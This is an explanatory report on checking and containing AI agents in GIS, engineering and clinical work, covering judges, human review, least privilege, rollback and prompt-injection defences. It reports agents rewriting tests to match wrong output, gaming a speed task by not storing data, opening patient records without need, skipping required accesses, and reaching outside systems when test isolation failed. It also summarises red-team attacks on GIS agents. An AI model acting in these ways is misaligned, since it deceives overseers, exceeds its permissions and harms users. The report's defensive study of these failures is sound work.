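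Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code and revise it before submitting, which often helped. With a simple harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), but only 77.1% in all three (pass^3). The agents still submitted 249 wrong programs. Hamdi and colleagues studied how the agents had checked these programs and found six kinds of failure, several of which could occur in one run.

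| Failure of self-checking | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | An agent tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted mesh |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | An agent took the symmetry of a matrix as proof that the whole method was right |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | An agent misread a material property and used the same reading in both |
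| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | An agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% | An untested revision gave negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The shares are approximate because language models assigned the labels. Three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth decided the rest. The study also left out the runs that ended with a correct program. Weak tests may be common in those too, so the table can't show how much improving the tests would have helped.

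Some of these failures have simple remedies. A harness can reject any program that differs from the version last tested, and it can keep old tests where the agent cannot edit them. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, but neither helps when the test itself is based on a wrong idea.

### Why a test can share the error

A test compares a program's output with an expected value. If the agent works out that value from its own understanding of the task, any misunderstanding affects both the program and the test.

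Suppose the planner's agent believes that one unit in the schools layer is one metre on the ground. It draws a circle with a radius of 500 units and writes a test that expects an area of π × 500² ≈ 785,000 square metres. The test measures the circle in the same map units, so the two numbers match even though the circle covers only a quarter of the land it should. Repeating the test for every school in the city would not reveal the error.

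Asking the same model again may not help either. It can repeat its mistake, as in Park and colleagues' lithium scripts, or defend it, as Claude did in the graphene study.

A better test takes its expected value from a source outside the agent's reasoning, such as a textbook solution, a measurement or another program's output. For the buffer, the agent could measure the distance between two landmarks in the layer and compare it with the known distance. The agent could also check a property that must hold under any interpretation of the task. For example, if every point on the edge of an elastic sheet moves one centimetre to the right, every point inside must do the same.

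A property of this kind exposed an error in the study by Hamdi and colleagues. Fable had written a program for rubber-like materials, and its results differed from an exact solution for a uniform stretch by only about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, a separate tester, could run the compiled program but not read its source code. It first found a mistake in how the program calculated stiffness. It then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, and a point inside moved by a different amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version was correct. The exact solution had not revealed the error because a uniform stretch is too simple a case.

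With Astra programming and Fable testing, pass^3 reached 88.8%, the highest in the study. Working alone and without running code, the two models reached 68.8% and 79.4%. The pair could also run and revise programs, so the separate tester may account for only part of the gain. The tester still approved six wrong programs in 85 attempts. Both models had read the same task description, so they could have misread it in the same way.

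### When no cheap oracle exists

Most of the oracles described so far depend on a formula, a physical law or a reference answer, but some of the most important questions in professional work have none of these.

Calculation cannot establish which schools have closed, or whether a planner who writes "within 500 m" means walking distance. In medicine, a program can recalculate a dose or a risk score, but no formula can confirm a whole treatment plan. Even the patient's recovery weeks later would be weak evidence that the plan was right, because patients also recover despite poor treatment.

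Complicated simulations may have no exact solution to compare with, and comparing them with another calculation may not settle whether they are correct. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's GEOS input for a published benchmark of carbon dioxide storage and compared seven quantities over 1,000 simulated years with results others had submitted. One quantity differed by 1.6%. The other six differed by at least 50%, and the amount of gas in part of the sealing layer ended at more than three times the published figure. The comparison does not show which calculation was more accurate, or whether the differences came from how each group extracted its figures.

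A result that passes its checks is therefore trustworthy only for the properties those checks cover. The harness for GEOS sensibly does not accept a simulation if a required check lacks the data it needs. An agent for planners could likewise report that it had confirmed the size of the buffers but not the status of the schools, so the planner would know that she still had to check the schools.

She may be able to answer part of it by calling a sample of the schools. If 10 of the 50 schools on the map have closed, calling 10 at random gives her a 92% chance of reaching at least one closed school. If only one has closed, the chance is 20%, and she would have to call all 50 to be sure of reaching it.

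## Review by another model or by a person

When no calculation can show whether an agent's work is right, a person or a second language model has to read and judge it.

### How a reviewing model reaches a verdict

Researchers usually call a language model a judge when it reviews another model's work. If the harness acts on the judge's verdicts, the judge is a model-based guardrail.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to order potassium if a patient's level is low. Before the order goes through, the harness sends the judge the doctor's request, the record of the run so far, the proposed order and instructions on what to check. The record includes the server's responses, so the judge can compare the dose with the laboratory result. The judge replies in a fixed format that ordinary code can read, with fields such as the verdict, its confidence, the step that went wrong and the kind of error. Depending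 on the verdict, the harness runs the order, returns it to the agent with an explanation, or asks a person.

A reviewer can assess things that no written rule covers, such as whether a plan fits a patient's history. But reviewers can be wrong, so they catch some harmful actions and miss others.

### Clinical errors planted in correct runs

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in correct work to measure how many LLM judges miss. The study started with 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and 15 added medication tasks. Agents produced 137 of these runs, and scripts produced the rest. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one clinical error each and 60 with only harmless edits, such as reordered fields. Six open-weight models judged every run.

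A judge that flags everything catches every error, so the main score subtracts the false alarms:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The score depended heavily on what the judge could read. Each row in this table adds something to the row above.

| What the judge received | Correct runs flagged | Δ if the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ if it changed the answer |
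|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the server's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. They needed the server's responses to check a reported value, such as a potassium level, against the real one. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong number easier to accept.

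The next table shows which errors the judges caught when they could read everything. The last column shows the results for a rule-based checker, which is ordinary code with access to the full record.

| Planted error | Runs | Average judge | Majority of the six | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
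| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges missed misreported values most often. These values account for all 18 of the more dangerous errors that a majority of the judges missed. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine, the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might help judges catch some of these errors.

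The 95% for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the judges told faulty runs from correct ones. Ghafouri reports a Δ of at most 0.74 for this kind of error, which implies that the judges also flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals. The benchmark's own grader did worse, accepting all 38 runs with skipped checks.

One judge, MedGemma, is Gemma 3 with further training on medical material. It approved four of the nine runs that contained a dangerous tenfold overdose, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a medical model isn't automatically a better judge of medical work.

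The tasks were short, with one planted error each, and the study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may judge better. The study also can't show how often the rule-based checker raises false alarms, because it included only originals that passed that checker.

### Judging words or tool calls

An agent can write a harmless reply and still make a harmful tool call, which is a reason to have the judge read the call itself. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared judging the reply with judging the call on 400 scenarios, such as a request to make a system's password file readable by every user. In one version, a judge read the agent's written reply and decided whether its tools could run. In another, the judge read each proposed call with its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. A third version also let the agent revise a blocked plan.

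| Unsafe calls that ran | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Judge reads the reply | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Judge reads the tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| The same, with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Verma and his co-authors conclude that developers should check actions instead of text. Their results support this only weakly, because the difference between the two judges could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). With Claude, reading the reply worked better. They explain that when Claude refuses in writing, it usually doesn't make the tool call either.

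The clearest finding is that having a judge check the calls and allow revisions works better than having no judge (p = 0.007). Even with a judge, about two thirds as many unsafe calls ran as without one. The judges wrongly flagged only about 2% of cases, and the agents completed just as many tasks. The researchers were testing their own company's product, so an independent test would be valuable.

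Reading only the agent's reply helped somewhat in this study but not at all in Ghafouri's, probably because the kinds of harm differed. The reply to a plainly dangerous request often shows whether the agent will comply, but a dose with the wrong unit shows up only in the order.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 2% are harmful. The judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

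| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms are right, or about a quarter. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

If a quarter of all actions were harmful, 84% of the same judge's alarms would be correct, but if only 0.2% were harmful, just 3% would be. So as the agent improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. Ghafouri did this calculation for the strongest judge in the clinical study and found that 25% of its warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

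A developer might add a second judge to catch the 40 harmful actions that the first one missed. If the second judge also misses 20% of harmful actions, and its misses are independent of the first judge's, only 8 of the 40 will get through. But two judges often find the same cases difficult. With the same overall miss rate, the second judge might miss 80% of what the first one missed, and 32 would get through. The second judge also adds false alarms. If those are independent of the first judge's and either judge can block an action, the number of harmless actions blocked rises from 490 to about 956.

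Ghafouri's judges were closer to the second case. Combining all six raised Δ only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they mostly made the same mistakes. For misreported values, the majority vote did worse than the average judge (35% versus 49%) because the few judges that detected a wrong value were outvoted.

Adding a different kind of reviewer helped more. The rule-based checker caught every ignored laboratory result but none of the wrong codes, which the judges nearly always caught. Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 96%.

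### A model checking its own work

The model that runs an agent is likely to miss some of the same mistakes when it reviews the agent's work, but developers who already use the strongest available model may have no better reviewer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can check its own work when it can look things up.

Their system starts with ten separate attempts at a task. One copy of the model looks for points where the attempts disagree and tries to settle them by reading source files or recalculating figures. A second copy checks the points where all ten agree, looking for evidence against them and for requirements that every attempt overlooked. Neither copy can read the other's findings. A third copy, which starts without the history of the other two, receives both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. The copies also have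 a library of written checks, such as testing whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

Suppose the planner's agent makes ten maps this way. If some include closed schools (Fault B) and others don't, the first copy will probably notice the difference and look for a status column. If all ten have buffers in stretched map units (Fault A), the first copy has no such difference to notice, and the second copy has to think of measuring a circle's radius in ground distance.

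Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of office tasks, including work in banking, law and spreadsheets. The average score rose from 47.2 for a single attempt to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. The same models with the same tools, but without the division of labour or the written checks, scored 50.7 and 53.1. Putting both investigations into one context lowered Opus's score by only 0.8 points, so separate contexts seem to matter less than knowing what to check.

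Agreement among Opus's answers was a poor sign of correctness. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%, so a majority vote would have discarded many correct answers.

Used on its own, challenging shared answers raised Opus's average to 52.6, and in the answers the researchers examined, it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right. But it left many shared errors uncorrected. In about 70% of those, the model had checked a correct intermediate figure, and the mistake came in a later step. The system also needs ten attempts at every task. The study's roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $40 for each set of ten before any checking.

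### Where a person can step in

A person can approve single actions if the harness pauses before a tool call and shows it to the user. This differs from the confirmations described earlier only if the user actually examines the action, which a rule cannot ensure even if it requires them to click "yes". A person can also review intermediate results if the agent stops at chosen points to present them. With professional sign-off, a clinician or engineer examines the finished work and takes responsibility for it.

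The planner would probably approve the call "buffer, schools, 500 metres" whether or not it contained an error. A pause after the agent has chosen its data could work better, because someone who knows the city could spot the closed schools in a list of 50. At sign-off, the planner might see only a plausible map. A review at a particular stage can also cover the wrong thing, as in Chiang and He's graphene simulation, where the check missed the gas speed.

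### Do reviewers notice the errors?

Most of the controlled experiments come from medicine, and many find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

Reviewing an AI draft is perhaps the closest of these tasks to checking an agent's work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

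Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers could come to trust an agent in the same way after it has drawn correct maps for weeks.

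In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first judged for themselves whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one only 38 times (7%), though they corrected a wrong one even less often (29 times). Time pressure did not make changes from correct to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The pathologists appear to have done much better than the radiologists, but the 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures because the 560 assessments include those with correct advice. Forming an opinion first may have protected the pathologists. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance.

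Training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. The doctors worked on six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those of the doctors given unaltered advice. The paper attributes this gap to automation bias, but no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much the unaltered advice helped the other doctors.

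Signs of quality, such as citations, can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted the model's wrong answers 92% of the time when these had no citation, but only 35% of the time when a citation appeared to support them. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because the wrong answers that had them may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. The doctors also accepted 77% of the correct answers that had a citation, compared with 34% of those that didn't.

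Showing reviewers a model's reasoning does not reliably protect them from its wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of the model's misleading answers on doctors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. This is worrying for engineering simulators, where checking a result may take hours.

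### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. No one in these experiments had to approve hundreds of tool calls in a day, so the results don't show how quickly it sets in. At one minute each, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the earlier example would take about 167 hours, while reviewing only the judge's 650 alarms would take about 11 hours.

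The reviewer would then face three false alarms for every real one, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to disregard an aid. Suppose she lets through 40% of the harmful actions that the judge flagged, a rate in the middle of the range for the faulty drafts. Those 64 actions would go through along with the 40 that the judge missed and she never saw. A harness that blocked every flagged action would let only those 40 through, but it would also block 490 harmless ones that a person could have released.

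A judge can also help the person review work, not just send it to her. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial does not show how much each cue contributed.

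### The case for human review

People make many of these mistakes in experiments where the AI is wrong much more often than a useful tool would be and nobody's health depends on the answer. They may be more careful in real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all AI drafts before sending them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* found that 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited.

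A doctor working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two later trials in which doctors working with a model again did not clearly beat the model alone.

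These trials use written cases that already contain the relevant facts, so they leave out some of what a reviewer can contribute. In a hospital, a doctor can ask about an allergy missing from the record or notice that the patient looks worse than the laboratory results suggest. A second model working from the same record can do neither. A clinician or engineer who signs the work is also answerable for it, unlike a model.

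Review takes time, sometimes more than the agent saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that correcting an AI draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on questions that they can answer and the software can't. For example, it is better to ask the planner "Which of these 50 schools are still open?" than "Approve this buffer?"

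## Limiting damage from mistakes and hostile instructions

Some errors will get past every rule, check and reviewer. Developers can still limit the harm by restricting what the agent can access and by making its changes easy to inspect and reverse. These measures help whether the agent misreads a request or follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its data.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) recommends it for agents that control a user's computer. It limits what an attacker can do through the agent, and the damage if the agent misinterprets a vague request and deletes the wrong files.

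A sensible default is read-only access, where the agent needs separate permission to change anything. A GIS agent could do little under a strict version of this rule, since Pothuri and colleagues list only six of their 128 functions as read-only inspection tools. But functions such as the one that assigns a coordinate system write their result to a separate output file, so a harness can protect the city's original layers and let the agent write to its own folder.

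In a hospital, an agent can violate a patient's privacy just by reading their details. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested how often agents open patients' identifying details without needing them. They ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 invented patient records. They put unique marker text in these details so they could tell whether an agent that opened them also revealed them in its answer. They also varied the strictness of the privacy policy in the agent's instructions and the wording of the request. Most wordings pushed the agent to open the details.

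At the loosest policy level, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the details in 14% to 97% of the trials that did not require them. The strictest policy reduced this to 1.3% to 6.7%. In roughly half or more of the remaining cases, the marker text did not appear in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answer would have missed the unnecessary access. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the details unnecessarily, but at one policy level it skipped 15.4% of the accesses its tasks required.

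If the harness receives the task type with the request, it can withhold the tool that opens identifying details, and then no wording of the request can make the agent use it. If the harness must infer the user's intent from free text, it needs a model to judge each access. When DeepSeek judged its own requests under the strictest policy, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers gave the judge the same criterion they had used to label the tasks.

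### One edit to the city's map database

Suppose the planner has phoned the schools and found that 10 of the 50 have closed. She asks the agent to record this in the city's map database, which would prevent Fault B on future maps. Two schools are called Hillside, and only one has closed. The agent matches the schools by name and marks both as closed.

The agent's account can read the database but can write only to a working copy of the schools layer. It changes 11 records there, while everyone else still sees the old data. An ordinary program then compares the copy with the original and produces a preview of each changed record with its old and new values. The planner gave the agent 10 schools, so a list of 11 should make her look again. She could not spot the mistake from the tool call, because it would contain only the 10 names she gave. The program can also enforce simple rules, such as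 rejecting any edit that moves a school or changes more than 20 records.

Suppose she approves the edit anyway. Before committing it to the real database, the harness has to check whether the data have changed since the agent read them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a simple version check reacts to every change, including harmless ones. The planner's edit is still valid if a colleague has corrected a school's phone number, but not if the council has just decided to keep one of the ten schools open. A check on the school's current status would tell these cases apart. The harness should then write either all the approved changes or none of them, so that a crash can't leave the layer half updated.

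The department also keeps a log that the agent cannot edit. The log records the request, the data the agent read, the old and new values, and the name of the person who approved the change. Two weeks later, a parent complains that Hillside school, which is still open, has disappeared from the map. The log shows which edit marked it as closed, and the department can restore that one record. Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase two weeks of other people's work.

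*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a general system of this kind. It applies an agent's changes to a copy, holds outgoing messages in a queue, and checks the whole task before anything takes effect. It also tracks how the agent uses the results of earlier steps in later ones, because calls that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent might read a log file that contains a password, summarise it, and post the summary to a chat channel.

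In a test of 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, existing kinds of defence stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, though the test used Cordon's own rules to define a violation. A system like Cordon could stop a command that deletes hundreds of files. It would probably not detect that an agent had changed the status of the wrong Hillside school, because changing a school's status is a permitted edit.

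### Where undo fails

Rollback works only on data that the system controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that effects on the outside world often can't be undone. It found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback.

| Action | Reversible until | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a drug | The patient takes it | Monitor the patient and treat any harm |
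| Sending a design to a milling machine | The machine starts to cut | Scrap the part and make another |
| Drawing a public map of land near schools | Someone relies on the published map | Publish a correction, which some readers will miss |

*Always-On Agents* and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) both describe compensation, a new action meant to make up for one the system cannot reverse. Compensation may be a poor substitute for reversal, since a family that has already rented a flat because of a wrong map gains little from a corrected map. The best time for a preview and approval is therefore just before the irreversible step, which for a prescription means before the pharmacy hands over the drug.

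Repeating an action can be as harmful as choosing the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues note that a server may carry out a request but fail to confirm it in time. The agent may then send a medication order again, and the patient could get a double dose. To prevent this, the harness can give each order a unique number, and the server can ignore any order whose number it has already processed.

### Why general access has to go

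These controls work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Suppose a developer gives the planner's agent the tested buffer tool and the preview step but also leaves it a command shell, a program that runs any instruction typed into it. The agent can then write its own buffer script, so Fault A can recur. If the shell can reach the real database, the agent can also change it without a preview. Unrestricted file access creates the same risk to the data, and unrestricted network access lets the agent send records out or download other programs.

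Blocking particular commands is a weak remedy because an agent can write the same operation in many ways. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in which Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. It is safer to remove the shell or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files the agent needs and has no network connection.

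Removing general code also takes away useful abilities, such as sorting and filtering results. Zhou and colleagues offer a compromise called Elba, in which the agent writes programs in Haskell. A Haskell program's type shows which outside effects it can have, such as writing a file. Elba checks the type before the program runs and rejects any program with an effect the developer has not allowed.

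In a test of agents that compile lists of references, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. Elba's agent made no such errors in 925, because it could write only entries fetched directly from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. It could still choose an irrelevant paper. A mapping agent could work in the same way, calculating freely with the results but creating buffers by only one permitted method.

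### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in data that an agent will read. It can succeed because the model receives the user's request and the data as one body of text, and may treat a sentence in the data as a command.

In a GIS, a hostile instruction could sit in a text column of a layer, where a person looking at the map would never see it. In engineering, it could be a label on a drawing. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists clinical notes, scanned documents and patient messages as possible carriers in healthcare. *AgentFAIR* (2026), which describes a tool for rating geospatial datasets, treats the pages and descriptions that come with a dataset as untrusted. The tool has not been tested against prompt injection, and the paper advises against offering it as a public service until it has.

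An injected instruction doesn't have to take effect immediately. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that keep information between requests, so text saved today could influence an action next week. The damage still depends on what the agent can access. If it has read-only access and no network connection, an injected instruction might lead to a wrong map, but it could not alter the database or send out patients' records.

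### Two security tests of GIS agents

Two studies from 2026 tested commercial GIS agents that help customers find satellite images. In both, a language model played a hostile user and adapted its messages to the agent's replies.

Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, compared three set-ups: no protection, safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and a separate filter that checks messages before they reach the agent. They built the filter with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit. Another model scored each attack from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

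The filter stopped every attack, so all its scores were 0. But the researchers found it too rigid for normal conversation and ran their remaining experiments without it. They do not report how many harmless requests it refused. A filter that blocked every message would also have scored 0, so the result cannot show whether this one is practical.

Safety instructions worked better than no protection, but some attacks still succeeded. Attempts to manipulate the agent's data requests scored only 0.09 on average, though a few scored 1. In those cases, the attacker posed as someone with authority and got the agent to add harmful settings to a request.

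Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, tested whether better instructions help. They used DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, to add examples of attacks to the agents' instructions. They ran eight kinds of attack, each in 100 conversations before the change and 100 after.

| Attacker's aim | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain internal instructions and addresses | 0% | 0% |
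| Obtain access keys | 0% | 0% |
| Use the agent for unrelated tasks | 77% | 66% |
| Draw it into casual chat | 12% | 10% |
| Pressure it with competitors' offers | 39% | 39% |
| Get it to accept impossible image specifications | 29% | 31% |
| Get recommendations without a usable location | 21% | 22% |
| Make it abandon its output format | 1% | 0% |

The only sizeable change, the fall from 77% to 66%, could be due to chance, since there were 100 conversations on each side. The paper's conclusion also claims an improvement against pressure with competitors' offers, but its figures do not show one. The new instructions made no difference to the attacks on recommendations, which are the most relevant to professional work. The researchers suggest enforcing such requirements outside the model, before the recommending agent runs. For instance, ordinary code could prevent the agent from starting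 without a valid location.

No attempt to steal information succeeded, which is encouraging, but 100 failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 3%, and a real attacker can keep trying. The test also used the same small model as the agent, the attacker and the judge. In the earlier study, a stronger attacking model was better at manipulating data requests.

In both studies the attacker always wrote to the agent as a user, so neither tested instructions hidden in data. The second study lists injection through geospatial metadata as future work.

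### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and uses this to decide what the agent may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was untrusted, and secret if any was secret. Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy such as this one:

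| What the model has read | Change the database | Send a message outside |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planner's request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Also a layer from an unknown source | Blocked | Blocked |
| Also confidential city records, but no outside data | Allowed | Blocked |

The labels depend on the source of the text and not on its wording, so even a very persuasive injected instruction cannot change them.

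With this policy alone, an agent that has read one untrusted layer can do very little. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the model and gives the model only a name for each, such as "result_1". The model can run the buffer tool on result_1 without reading its text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a related system, CaMeL, in which the planning model writes a program for the task and a separate model processes the untrusted data.

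Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the contents of the data. To update the schools layer from an outside list, the agent has to know which schools are listed as closed. A second model, with no tools, can read each entry and return one of two permitted answers, "open" or "closed". An instruction injected into an entry could then change that answer, but it could not make the agent delete the layer.

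Information-flow control does not prevent Fault B, because the answer may still be wrong. It limits which actions untrusted data can cause, but it cannot determine whether the data are true. It also depends on correct labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's guarantee of secrecy does not cover leaks through the choice of action. For example, if an agent sends a message only when a patient has a certain diagnosis, the message reveals the diagnosis even if its text is blank.

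The main drawback is that the policies also block legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues measured this on office chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. All four models they tested resisted every standard attack even without the policies. The researchers then simulated a worst case in which the model that read an injected instruction was made to carry it out.

| Worst-case test, range across four models | Without policies | With policies |
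|---|---|---|
| Injections resisted | 58–84% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 67–76% | 40–48% |

Even when nobody attacked, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 10 of the 21 ordinary tasks with the policies, compared with 18 without them. The loss might be smaller for a planning department that works mostly with its own trusted layers, and larger for a hospital agent that reads patients' messages all day. The harness could ask a person about blocked actions instead of refusing them, which would recover some of the lost work but create more requests for approval.

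### The test environment and the real one

Developers normally test these protections in a simulated environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can pass every test and still fail in use, because the written requirements may leave out something people want and the test environment may differ from the real one. In one of its examples, an agent told to speed up a data storage program made it about six times faster by not storing the data at all. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could regenerate them on request.

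Tests of clinical agents have a similar gap. According to Ghafouri, the record server in MedAgentBench acknowledges an order without saving it. An agent tested there never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier orders, such as a duplicate prescription in the record.

Test environments can also be less isolated than their developers believe. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' real systems because isolation failed. In its report, Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than an AI model alignment failure". Krentsel and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default and verifying the isolation before a test begins.

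They also recommend introducing software in stages. The city could first have the agent repeat last year's edits on an old copy of the database. Next, the agent could receive real requests while staff made the actual changes and compared its proposals with their own work. One planner could then use it for small edits, and the rest of the department could follow if few of those edits needed correcting. Before the agent changes the live database, someone should practise restoring it from a backup, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

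Even then, the data can change in ways that the tests did not cover. For example, if every test assumed that no two schools share a name, a program can check each new version of the layer and pause the agent's edits if it finds two schools called Hillside.
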